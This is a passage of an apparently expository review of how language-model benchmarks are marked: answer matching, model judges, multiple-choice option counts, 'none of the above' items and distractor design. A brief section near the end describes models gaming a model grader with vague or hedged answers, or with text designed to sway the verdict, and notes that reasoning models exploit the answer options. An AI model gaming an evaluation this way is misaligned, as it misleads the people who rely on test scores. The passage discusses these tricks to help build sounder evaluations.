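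Judge models also tend to give high ratings when they have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on replies to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and the same judge often rated the same reply differently across runs.

### Answer matching

In answer matching, the second model (the matcher) is given the reference answer, so it doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tell the matcher that a reply must contain at least as much information as the reference to count as a match. The reply "Labrador" therefore matches the reference "dog", but not the other way round.

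The matcher can use more labels than right and wrong. In *SanSi* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 labels each reply correct, partial, hedged or wrong. A hedged reply gives several candidates, one of which is right, such as "Sydney or Canberra", and gets no credit. In two simple checks, the grader gave the label "correct" to all 9,144 replies that matched a reference word for word, and "wrong" to all 499 replies that the researchers had moved to a different question. Any grader should pass these checks, although they are little evidence of how well it handles borderline cases.

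Matchers make mistakes in both directions on those. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on Korean law, a model grader given the official answers agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. It wrongly accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, but more often it wrongly rejected replies that gave more detail than a brief official answer. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system was asked in German which dragons nest in a fictional mountain range. It named the right species and quoted the sentence that proved it. A human gave the reply a 4, but the model grader gave it a 1, its lowest score, apparently because of the quoted sentence.

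A matcher may also grade by its own knowledge when that conflicts with the reference, a failure that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines. The resulting grade may be right if the reference is out of date, but the matcher then has the same weakness as a judge without a reference.

### Comparing the methods on mathematics

Chandak and colleagues compared multiple choice, model judges and answer matching on the same questions. They began with the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a program can determine by rule which free answers are correct. MATH also has a multiple-choice version. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

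Their measure of agreement is *Scott's pi*, which allows for agreement by luck. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a useless grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Suppose that the truth counts a share *p* of the answers as correct and the grader counts a share *q*. Writing *m* for the average of *p* and *q*, the agreement expected by chance is

*P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

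and, with *P*ₒ as the observed agreement,

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the grader that accepts everything, *m* is 0.85, *P*ₑ is 0.745 and π is about −0.18.

The table shows the results on MATH. The last column converts π into ordinary agreement, assuming that half of the answers are correct and that the grader marks half as correct. This is close to the real situation for the matchers, which mark about 52% of the model's answers as correct.

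| Method | Scott's pi | Equivalent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 | 99% |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 | 98.5% |
| Model judge without a reference, DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 | 86% |
| Each option judged separately | 0.43 | 72% |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 | 63% |
| Most probable option, with the options hidden from the model | 0.07 | 54% |

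A tiny model that was given the reference answer graded far better than a model almost 400 times its size that wasn't. The large model was also excellent at grading once it had the reference, so it graded worse without one because it had to solve the problems itself.

For multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them. Judging each option separately removes most of this advantage and gives an accuracy of about 50%, very close to the true figure. However, this method's agreement of 0.43 shows that it often credited the model for the wrong questions, so a test can measure a model's total accurately without reliably identifying which problems it can solve.

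The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. A matcher or judge marks the same reply that the program checked for correctness, while a multiple-choice test requires the model to answer again. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so even a second free answer would disagree with the first on some questions. Part of the gap between 0.26 and 0.97 comes from this variation rather than from the format. Most of the errors are in one direction, which is better evidence than the gap that the options helped.

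### Comparing the methods on knowledge questions

The MATH results could be a special case, since mathematical expressions are often easy to compare. Chandak and colleagues therefore repeated the study on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They removed the options and used the text of the correct one as the reference answer.

Two of the researchers independently compared 800 replies on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA Diamond with the reference answers. The replies came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The graders could search the web and use a calculator, and they allowed numerical errors of up to 1%. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. The analysis uses the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that met both criteria.

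The methods ranked in the same order as on MATH. Recent large DeepSeek and Llama models, used as matchers, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did worse. More than 80% of the errors DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini made as judges came from accepting wrong replies. Ordinary multiple choice and judging each option separately agreed least with the human grades.

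This is strong evidence that a recent model can replace a person in comparing a reply with a reference. It doesn't show whether the references are correct, because the human graders used them too. The study also kept only questions with a single answer, where matching works best.

### When the reference is incomplete

Feng and colleagues tested graders against the facts instead of the reference answers. They used EVOUNA, a collection of replies by five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to general-knowledge questions. Two people looked up the facts for 400 replies without seeing the references, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the sampled replies that EVOUNA labeled wrong were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it labeled right were factually wrong.

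The next table gives the results for five graders. The two model-based methods in its last rows used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | Average credit given to wrong answers | Average credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Reply contains a reference | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, an older model trained to compare answers | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Answer matching, right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% |
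| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Exact match did even worse here than in the researchers' first experiment, probably because chat systems tend to answer in full sentences. Answer matching rarely accepted wrong replies, but it gave correct ones about a fifth less credit than they deserved.

FactForm is Feng and colleagues' own method. A language model first searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short note of the relevant facts. A grader model then fills in a fixed form that records, among other things, whether the reply matches a reference answer and whether the note supports the reply. A program turns the form into a score. A reply that matches gets full credit unless it also contains a serious error. In other cases, the score normally depends on the note, and the grader uses its own knowledge only when the note lacks the relevant information.

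FactForm's advantage over answer matching comes entirely from replies that were rejected when compared with the references. Where the references were complete, plain matching was at least as good, and a bad note can lead FactForm to accept a wrong answer. When GPT-6.1 Terra was the grader instead, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the other methods. Someone writing a new test may find it simpler to check a sample of rejected replies and add the missing answers to the reference list.

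### How current short-answer tests are marked

Recent tests reduce the problem by choosing questions carefully. OpenAI's SimpleQA uses questions that have a single, indisputable short answer that won't change over time. A model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces its instructions. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so if the reference is "120k", the grader should accept "124k" and "115k" but reject "113k". "San Francisco" is acceptable without "California", and "1.75" needs no unit if the question asked for metres. A wrong answer is still graded incorrect if the model adds "I'm not sure, but I think".

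*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps the three grades but revises the grading instructions, because newer models often write long replies to simple questions. Typical disagreements between graders include how to grade a reply that corrects an assumption in the question, or one that gives an approximate figure for how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour.

These instructions seem to work well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) used the SimpleQA template with a Qwen3 model as the grader, and compared the grader's verdicts on 240 random replies with labels that people had assigned without knowing those verdicts. The grader agreed with 97.1% of the labels, compared with 83.8% for text matching against a list of accepted names.

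Chandak and colleagues note that short answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are also marked by matching. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, uses a model grader too, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) gives its grader a list of acceptable answers for each short-answer question. It also uses a model to mark multiple-choice replies when a program can't find the chosen letter, so multiple-choice tests sometimes use model graders too.

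Several models can also grade an answer by vote. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reference answer and took their majority verdict. This verdict matched that of the majority of human graders 95.33% of the time, while any two of the humans agreed 91.90% of the time. The comparison favors the models because a majority is less erratic than a single person, but the automatic grading was still about as consistent as the human grading.

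### What marking costs

Chandak and colleagues' graders spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro reply. At that rate, one person would need nearly 17 hours to grade 1,000 replies, and about 280 hours to grade 1,000 replies from each of 17 models.

The researchers added up the cost of evaluating 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Answer matching with DeepSeek V3 cost no more in total than multiple choice, and matching with the smaller Llama 4 Scout cost less, even though a second model had to read every reply.

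Free-answer questions cost less because models write shorter replies to them. All 17 models wrote more on average when given options, and the extra text cost more than matching the free answers. When a question has options, models typically solve it first and then compare their result with the options. If nothing fits, they try again or go through the options one by one.

This applies to models that write out their reasoning. Reading the choice directly from a model's probabilities still takes far less compute, but it can't measure what a model can do when it reasons.

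Feng and colleagues report that, at 2026 prices, marking each reply twice cost about $0.0008 with answer matching and $0.0034 with FactForm. A 1,000-question test would cost about $0.80 or $3.40 per model, so price is no longer a serious reason to prefer multiple choice for short factual answers.

Marks from a model grader may be harder to reproduce than marks from an answer key, because companies can change or withdraw the models they host. Chandak and colleagues suggest using the same open model, whose weights anyone can keep, as the matcher throughout. When they switched between DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B, the rankings changed slightly, but not to a statistically significant degree. They also saw no sign that these matchers were biased towards their own replies.

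### Marking open-ended answers

A reference answer is less useful for open-ended questions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when it states the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many. In an experiment with summaries, a judge given one good summary as a reference tended to object to correct sentences in other summaries, although the size of the effect depended on the scoring method.

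Automatic measures of shared wording are also a poor way to grade free answers. Fan and colleagues rejected them for the long answers in LEXAM because a sound legal argument can share few words with the model answer, while an unsound one can repeat most of it. Adding "not" before "liable", for example, reverses the conclusion but barely changes the wording.

A judge can instead rate the whole answer on a scale, but the tester then has to decide how much partial credit to give. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) had a model rate free answers about videos from 0 to 100 by comparing them with a reference. On a typical version of the tests, about 80% of the answers were rated strictly between 0 and 100, so the share counted as correct depended heavily on the pass mark, and no pass mark was obviously right.

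People also find free answers hard to grade. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that received scores of 1, 7 and 8 from three examiners. The examiner who gave it a 1 accepted the general direction of the conclusion, but the essay didn't cite the decisive section of the law. Three model judges agreed more closely, giving it between 5.5 and 6, but their agreement doesn't settle how serious the omission was.

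Rubrics make such decisions in advance, but their most common flaw is that they reward long lists. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the physician and blogger allenlimd criticises a study in *Science* that reported scores of 89% for AI and 34% for doctors. The study's rubric gave points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A reply that ordered everything could therefore earn most of the points, while a doctor who ordered only the tests the patient needed could not. Penalties for harmful or irrelevant items would reduce this advantage.

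A claim-by-claim check uses a rubric that a model writes for each question. In *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026), the grader lists the claims in a source text that are necessary to answer the question and looks for each in the reply. It then marks the reply "complete", "partial" if a necessary claim is missing, or "incorrect" if a claim answers the question wrongly. For the open-ended Canberra question, the necessary claims would be the name of the city and the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne. A reply with both claims and a wrong founding date could still count as complete, because the date isn't necessary. To catch that error, the grader would also have to check every claim in the reply.

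Fan and colleagues combined expert-written instructions with several model judges. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the grading instructions and revised them until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's marks. The judges compare each answer with one written by a professor and take off points for mistakes such as invented statutes. Each answer gets the lowest of the scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek V3, which limits the effect of a judge favouring models from its own family. In a statistical comparison with human experts, even the lower of the two open models' scores tracked expert opinion better than the individual human judges did.

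Adding more judges doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a cheaper, specialised grading model had made with high confidence. The median verdict of three large language models repeated the error in 73 of them. The median was never more accurate than the best single judge in any of the study's tests, though the researchers picked that judge using the same results, which gives it some advantage. Testers therefore need experts to mark some of the answers, however many judges they use.

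### Exact marks and exact measurements

Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice more reliably measures how well a model does on a multiple-choice test. The mark shows exactly which option the model picked, but it is not an exact measure of whether the model could have answered the question.

The two formats are easier to compare if lucky guesses and grading mistakes count as the same kind of error. Let *a* be the share of questions the model can answer, *s* the share of right answers that lose credit, and *l* the share of the remaining questions that gain credit anyway. The expected score is

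*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*l*

Here *s* is the chance that a question the model can answer is marked wrong, and *l* is the chance that a question it can't answer is marked right. For blind guessing among four options, *s* is 0 and *l* is 0.25, so a model that can answer 60% of the questions would score 70%, which is 10 points too high. For answer matching in Feng and colleagues' experiment, *s* was 0.198 and *l* was 0.027, so the same model would score 49%, which is 11 points too low.

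Solving for *a* gives the corrected score:

*a* = (score − *l*) / (1 − *s* − *l*)

The denominator is 0.75 for multiple choice and about 0.78 for answer matching, so the correction magnifies chance errors by nearly the same amount. On these figures, free answers with poor references are hardly more precise than four-option questions. But Feng and colleagues may have sampled unusually many replies that the references rejected, so an ordinary test could have a lower *s*. When questions are clear and graders agree about 97% of the time, as they do under the SimpleQA instructions, free answers are clearly more precise than multiple choice.

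Whatever these numbers are, free answers also let a tester estimate the formula's *s* and *l* by having people check a sample of the replies, and mark all the replies again if the grader or a reference turns out to be bad. A chosen letter can't be checked this way, and the usual assumption that *l* is 1/*K* is especially doubtful for models trained to reason, which *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* finds are particularly good at using the options.

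### Questions that can't do without their options

The best argument for multiple choice is that many questions don't work in any other format. Chandak and colleagues report that removing unsuitable questions cut the size of their data by more than half. That figure mainly reflects MMLU-Pro, where a model selected about 5,500 of the 12,000 questions as answerable without options. The human graders then approved 493 of a sample of 800. If that rate held for all the selected questions, about 28% of the original test would remain. The model's selection was strict, so the true share of usable questions is probably higher. On GPQA Diamond, 126 of the 198 questions (64%) remained.

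In *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024) searched nine multiple-choice benchmarks for questions that could be asked without options, and kept 23,839 of 41,955 (57%). "Let x = 1. What is x << 3 in Python 3?" is suitable because the only correct answer is 8, but "Which of the following statements is true?" can't be answered without seeing the statements. They kept 91% of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions, but 55% in MMLU and 39% in HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a text.

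Some questions make sense without their options but have several correct answers. "Which of the following structures is part of the small intestine?" can be answered with the duodenum, the jejunum or the ileum, but a reference taken from the old key would list only one. A person can repair such a question by adding the other answers to the reference or by asking for the first part of the small intestine. Automatic filters can also discard usable questions. Myrzakhan and colleagues found that around 40% of a sample rejected by their first filter could be converted. The filter had often rejected these questions because they contained the words "which of".

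Losing questions in conversion also changes what a test covers. On MMLU-Pro, questions in law, psychology and history dropped out more often than those in engineering and the physical sciences, where many answers are numbers. A lower score on the converted test could come partly from this new mix of subjects, so a fair comparison uses only the questions that appear in both formats. Where the best answer is a matter of judgment, listing options may be the only way to make the question clear.

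### Gaming the grader, and testing weak models

A model might fool a model grader in ways that wouldn't work against an answer key, such as giving a vague answer, listing several candidates or including text designed to influence the verdict. Chandak and colleagues didn't test for this, and they warn that developers will optimise for whatever method a popular benchmark uses. They suggest publishing a multiple-choice score alongside the model-graded one, since a model that does well only with the model grader would be suspicious. Rules such as the "hedged" label in *SanSi* deal with the simplest tricks. Multiple choice can also be exploited, as Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to find many of the correct answers from the options alone.

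Free answers can also be too hard for weak models. If two models can't produce any of the answers, both score 0. On a four-option test, if one of them can rule out two distractors in every question and the other can rule out none, they would score 50% and 25% on average by guessing among the remaining options. Multiple choice therefore measures this kind of partial knowledge better, which is useful for tracking a model's progress early in training.

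The argument fails if weak models mostly guess. Myrzakhan and colleagues point out that many small models score close to 25% on MMLU, which makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose a model knows 2% of the answers on a 500-item test and guesses the rest blindly. The standard error of its estimated knowledge is 2.6 percentage points with four-option questions, which is more than the 2% it knows, and 0.6 points with perfectly marked free answers. The more informative format for a weak model depends on whether the model can rule out wrong options. To find out, a tester can check whether its multiple-choice score is clearly above chance.

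## How many options to offer and how to write the wrong ones

Extra options make a question harder to guess only if they are plausible, because a model can more easily rule out implausible ones. Adding London, Tokyo and Cairo to the item about Australia's capital makes it almost no harder to guess.

### Distractors that nobody picks

If a model that doesn't know the answer picks the correct option with probability *g*, the item has 1/*g* effective options. When the model is equally likely to pick any of four options, the item has 4 effective options. When it is equally likely to pick the correct option or one distractor, and never picks the other two, the item has 2 effective options, the same as a true/false question, despite the extra work of writing three distractors.

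Researchers in education call a wrong option that few people choose a *non-functioning distractor*. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* sets the threshold at 5% of test-takers and recommends removing or replacing any option below it. This threshold doesn't suit strong language models, because if a model answers 96% of a test correctly, the distractors can't reach 5% on average, however plausible they are. A tester can instead include weaker models in the trial and count each distractor's share of the wrong answers.

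A long list of options can even be easier than a short one. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used QuALITY, a reading test with four options per question, and grouped the questions into sets of five about the same article. They put each set's 20 options in one list and asked models to match each question with its answer. In another version, they kept the five correct answers but replaced the 15 distractors with correct answers from other sets. The table gives the average accuracy of five open models.

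| Format | Options in the list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 4 | 75.8% |
| Combined list, original distractors | 20 | 59.6% |
| Combined list, unrelated distractors | 20 | 84.2% |

The models did better with unrelated distractors than on the four-option questions, even though the chance of guessing a single answer correctly had fallen from 25% to 5%. Hardly any of the other 15 options related to the article, so the models were in effect matching five questions with five answers.

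In the harder list, the 16 options from neighbouring questions drew only 3% to 18% of the choices, depending on the model. Options from another question on the same topic are evidently weaker distractors than those written for the question itself.

### Why three options are usually enough for people

Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research concluded that a multiple-choice question should have one correct option and two plausible distractors. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes the main reason, which is that more options do little to improve the statistics of a test and typically lead to implausible distractors. Rodriguez also notes that two distractors take less time to write than three or four, and that students can answer more three-option questions in an hour, so an exam can cover more of the course. Extra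 options may also contain clues to other questions.

Medical exams show how hard it is to write a fourth distractor that works. In *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams*, Kilgour and Tayyaba examined four exam papers with five-option questions. Only 7.1% of the questions had four working distractors, 73.8% had two or fewer, and 14.2% had none.

Cutting the number of options doesn't make the remaining ones good. *Decreasing the options’ number in multiple choice questions* compared a five-option exam with a three-option one and found that 56% of the distractors in the five-option exam were non-functioning, compared with 44% in the three-option exam. Every distractor functioned in 36% of the three-option questions but only 6% of the five-option ones. However, 24% of the three-option questions had no functioning distractor, compared with 18% of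 the five-option ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Adding to the debate on the numbers of options for MCQs*, Tweed (2019) argues for longer lists of options in medical exams. Doctors facing a broad clinical case have more than five possibilities to consider, and examiners can still learn something about the few students who pick an unpopular option. Computer-based exams also make long lists practical.

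Some of Rodriguez's reasons matter less for language models. A model can read a few more options in very little time, and another model can write distractors for almost nothing. The statistical gain from a fourth option is still modest. If a model knows 60% of the answers, a tester needs 589 three-option items to match the precision of 500 four-option items, according to the formula for the standard error of chance-corrected accuracy. The three-option test has 1,178 distractors and the four-option test has 1,500, so a person who writes them by hand may prefer three options. If a model generates the distractors, four options are probably better as long as the fourth is plausible, because the test needs fewer questions.

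### From four options to ten

The best-known increase in the number of options came with *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), when leading models were all scoring about the same on MMLU. The team suspected that having only three distractors let models use shortcuts. They dropped 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models could answer, added harder science problems, and had GPT-4-Turbo write six more distractors per question. The resulting test has 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options.

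Writing these distractors was easier than checking them. Gemini 1.5 Pro searched for distractors that were actually correct, and human experts reviewed what it found. They recorded 2,266 such cases and removed those options, which is why 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options. Eltahir and colleagues had the same problem with their combined lists. Three models checked the QuALITY questions and flagged 7.5% as having a second acceptable answer. Adding options to a question makes it more likely that one meant to be wrong is actually correct.

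GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. Little of this drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If GPT-4o knew 85% of the MMLU answers and guessed the rest blindly, going from MMLU's four options to MMLU-Pro's ten would have lowered its score by only about 2 points. The other 14 points come from harder questions and more tempting distractors, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues also found that changing the wording of the prompt moved scores by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU, but that could also be due to the new questions.

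*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* is a better test of the number of options, because it uses the same 300 mathematics problems with five and with eleven options. The longer version has nine wrong numbers instead of three, and they are just as close to the correct answer. The number of options made no significant difference for GPT-4o or the two Llama models. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B sometimes did better with five options, Gemma by as much as 22 points. On a second set of problems, which required combining three facts from a short story, all five models showed significant differences, mostly in favour of five options.

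A model that calculates the answer and then looks for it in the list should do equally well however many wrong answers the list contains, which may be why the number of options had so little effect in mathematics. But 300 problems are too few to rule out a modest effect. Llama 3 8B lost 5 points with 11 options, which wasn't statistically significant but is close to the 4.5-point loss that the know-or-guess model predicts.

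### Lists of 100 options and more

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. They used 30 sentences with errors and lists of 4 to 100 options. For each error and list length, they ran 1,000 trials, drawing new correct sentences and shuffling the order every time. The easy version used only short, simple sentences as distractors, while the hard version also included longer and more complex ones. The last three models in the table come from Korean companies.

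| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Hard, 4 options | Hard, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

Here too, the kind of distractor mattered as much as the number. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with 99 easy distractors as with 3 from the hard version.

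Lee and Son conclude that four-option scores can overstate what models know. The falling scores alone don't show this, because a list of 100 gives a model 99 opportunities for a mistake instead of 3. Suppose a model has the same small chance of confusing the error with each correct sentence, independently of the others. If its accuracy with 4 options is *p*, its accuracy with 100 is *p*³³. For the hard version, this formula predicts 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.1% for EXAONE-4.0, and all five models did better than predicted. On the easy version, however, the formula predicts about 95% for EXAONE-4.0, which scored only 71.4%, so something about the long list itself seems to have caused errors.

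One possible cause is the length of the text. To test this, Lee and Son added irrelevant Korean prose, English translations, symbols or numbered lists before or after the options. The padded prompts had about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), at least as many as an ordinary 100-option prompt. With 100 options, the accuracy of the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 varied by less than 14 points depending on the padding, and the researchers conclude that length is a secondary factor. That seems right for Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy varied by at most 6 points. It is less certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy on the hard version varied by nearly 14 points, about half its drop from 4 options to 100. On the easy version, accuracy varied by 47 points for HyperCLOVAX-Think and 19 for EXAONE-4.0, so irrelevant text clearly affected both.

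The 100-option task probably no longer measures mainly knowledge. Recognising an error takes knowledge of Korean spelling, but finding one among 100 sentences is closer to proofreading, because each distractor is a separate spelling problem. In a list of 100 cities, by contrast, a model that knows Australia's capital only has to find Canberra. A tester could check by showing the sentences one at a time. If a model judges them correctly on their own but fails on the list, it has trouble with long lists rather than with spelling.

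In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 5 to 160 options on tasks such as finding the relevant passage for a question and choosing a diagnosis from hospital records. Accuracy fell as the number of options grew, and kept falling in an extension to 640. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text had little effect on the passage task for two of three models and slightly helped the third, but on the diagnosis task it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 8.5 points.

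At 160 options, Llama 3.1 8B regained about 20 points on both tasks when the researchers split the list into small groups and then had it choose among the winners. Combining its answers over several shuffled orders, which offsets its tendency to favour early options, helped about as much. The score on the full list therefore understated the model's knowledge, because the model could recognise many of the answers it had missed there. A test of facts with this many options also measures how well a model can choose from a long list.

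### "None of the above"

"None of the above" takes no effort to write. Designers usually put it in place of an existing option, which leaves the chance level at 1/*K*. Replacing a distractor makes little difference to a model that recognises the right answer, but replacing the key matters more because the model has to reject every remaining option instead of picking the most plausible one.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) tested 18 open models on six benchmarks after replacing a random option in the questions with "None of the above". Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%, with losses of 7 to 20 points. The models' ranking also changed, and the gap between Qwen2.5 7B and the higher-scoring Llama 3.1 70B grew from 2 points to 12.

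*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Scores barely changed when it replaced a wrong option, but fell by roughly 30% to 50% when it replaced the correct answer. DeepSeek V3, for instance, went from 90.8% to 65.7%. The loss was smallest in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is listed.

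Much of this loss reflects a tendency to pick one of the specific answers. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "none of the above", and its accuracy where that option was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its score on the standard questions barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%, so it had not learned many more facts. It also began to overuse the option, and its accuracy where "none of the above" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

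The wording of an option also affects accuracy. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, GPT-3.5 answered 32% of five-option problems correctly when the correct answer was always "None of the above", and 17% when that option read "Something else".

These are older models, but newer ones make similar mistakes when they answer without reasoning first. Eltahir and colleagues gave eleven models four-option reading questions that included "none of these". When the right answer was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong one 10% of the time, and the other ten models did so 12% to 56% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash also picked "none of these" in 18% of the questions where the right answer was present.

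"None of the above" doesn't suit questions that ask for the best answer. If a designer removes the best answer, the second best becomes the correct one, so "none of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues estimated that about 20% of MMLU questions are like this, and left them unchanged.

Even on a factual question, a model can correctly choose "none of the above" by elimination alone. If the question asks for the capital of Australia and the other options are Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, the model only has to reject those three cities and doesn't need to know that the answer is Canberra. A designer who still uses the option should make it the correct answer in one out of every *K* items, where *K* is the number of options per item. A model that always picks it, or that never picks it and guesses among the rest, will then score no better than chance.

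### Select all that apply

A *select-all-that-apply item* can have several correct options, and the model has to find all of them. For example, an item might ask "Which of these cities have been home to Australia's federal parliament?" and offer Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. The correct options are Melbourne, where parliament sat until 1927, and Canberra.

Four options allow 15 combinations with at least one city, so a random choice among them is exactly right 6.7% of the time, about the same as for a four-option multiple-true-false item. Ten options allow 1,023 combinations, which lowers the chance level to about 0.1%. If the model is told that two options are correct, only six pairs are possible with four cities, and the chance level rises to 16.7%.

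The best model in *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a collection of select-all-that-apply questions from fields including law and biomedicine, chose exactly the right options on only 41.8% of questions. The models often recognised some of the right options but misjudged how many there were, and simple changes to the prompt didn't solve this. As with the true/false version of CulturalBench, strict scoring could account for much of the low score. If mistakes are spread at random, a model that judges 84% of individual options correctly will get only 42% of five-option questions completely right.

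Select-all items are useful when the correct answer is a list, such as the side effects of a drug. Like multiple-true-false items, they add nothing when a fact has only one answer.

### What wrong answers reveal

Ordinary scoring treats all wrong answers alike. But a model that picks Sydney as the capital of Australia has probably learned a common misconception, while one that picks Perth may know very little about the country. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information such differences contain, using 189 models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks.

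They started from a statistical model that Darrell Bock devised in 1972 for human tests. It gives every option *k* its own baseline attractiveness *c*ₖ, and a slope *a*ₖ that describes how its appeal changes with a test-taker's ability θ. The probability of choosing the option is

*P*(*k*) = exp(*a*ₖθ + *c*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼθ + *c*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. Two distractors with different slopes appeal to models of different ability, so a choice between them helps to locate a model on the scale. Fei and colleagues added terms for position bias, for guessing on hard items and for how sharply a model's probabilities favour one option.

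Fisher information is the usual way to quantify how precisely an answer measures a language model's ability. Taking into account which distractor the language model preferred increased Fisher information by an average of 101% per item. Under the statistical model's assumptions, this is about equivalent to doubling the length of the test, and it reduces the standard error of the ability estimate by about 30%.

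Taking wrong answers into account helps more on short tests than on long ones. The researchers compared rankings of models based on part of the information with the ranking based on all of it, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical orders. Wrong answers alone gave 0.94 and right-or-wrong scores alone gave 0.98, so there is little left to gain with thousands of items. On a short test the gain is larger, and 41 carefully chosen items were enough to put about 92% of pairs of models in the same order as the full set did.

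The method needs the probability of each option, which some companies don't reveal. Fei and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning. A tester who sees only the chosen letters can still spot faulty questions and distractors. If strong models choose a particular distractor more often than weak ones do, the answer key may be wrong or the question ambiguous. A distractor that no model chooses needs replacing.

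### A weak set of distractors and a better one

The quickest way to get distractors is to borrow answers from other questions. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) did this with several benchmarks, and a question about a European country got three wrong options that weren't places. The researchers then had a Llama 3.1 model write distractors for general-knowledge and mathematics questions, and these were the kind of answer each question asked for.

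Distractors should also be about as well known as the correct answer. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, studied science questions from university courses and a public question set. For each option, they measured how much related text Wikipedia contained. Always picking the option with the most text, without looking at the question, beat chance by up to 9 points. Distractors written by language models often showed much the same pattern as those written by people, so having a model write them doesn't solve the problem.

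The table applies these points to the question "Which city is the capital of Australia?"

| Weak distractor | Fault | Replacement | Why it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | Almost any model can place it in Kenya | Sydney | The largest city, which many people mistake for the capital |
| Tasmania | A state, not a city | Melbourne | The seat of the federal parliament until 1927 |
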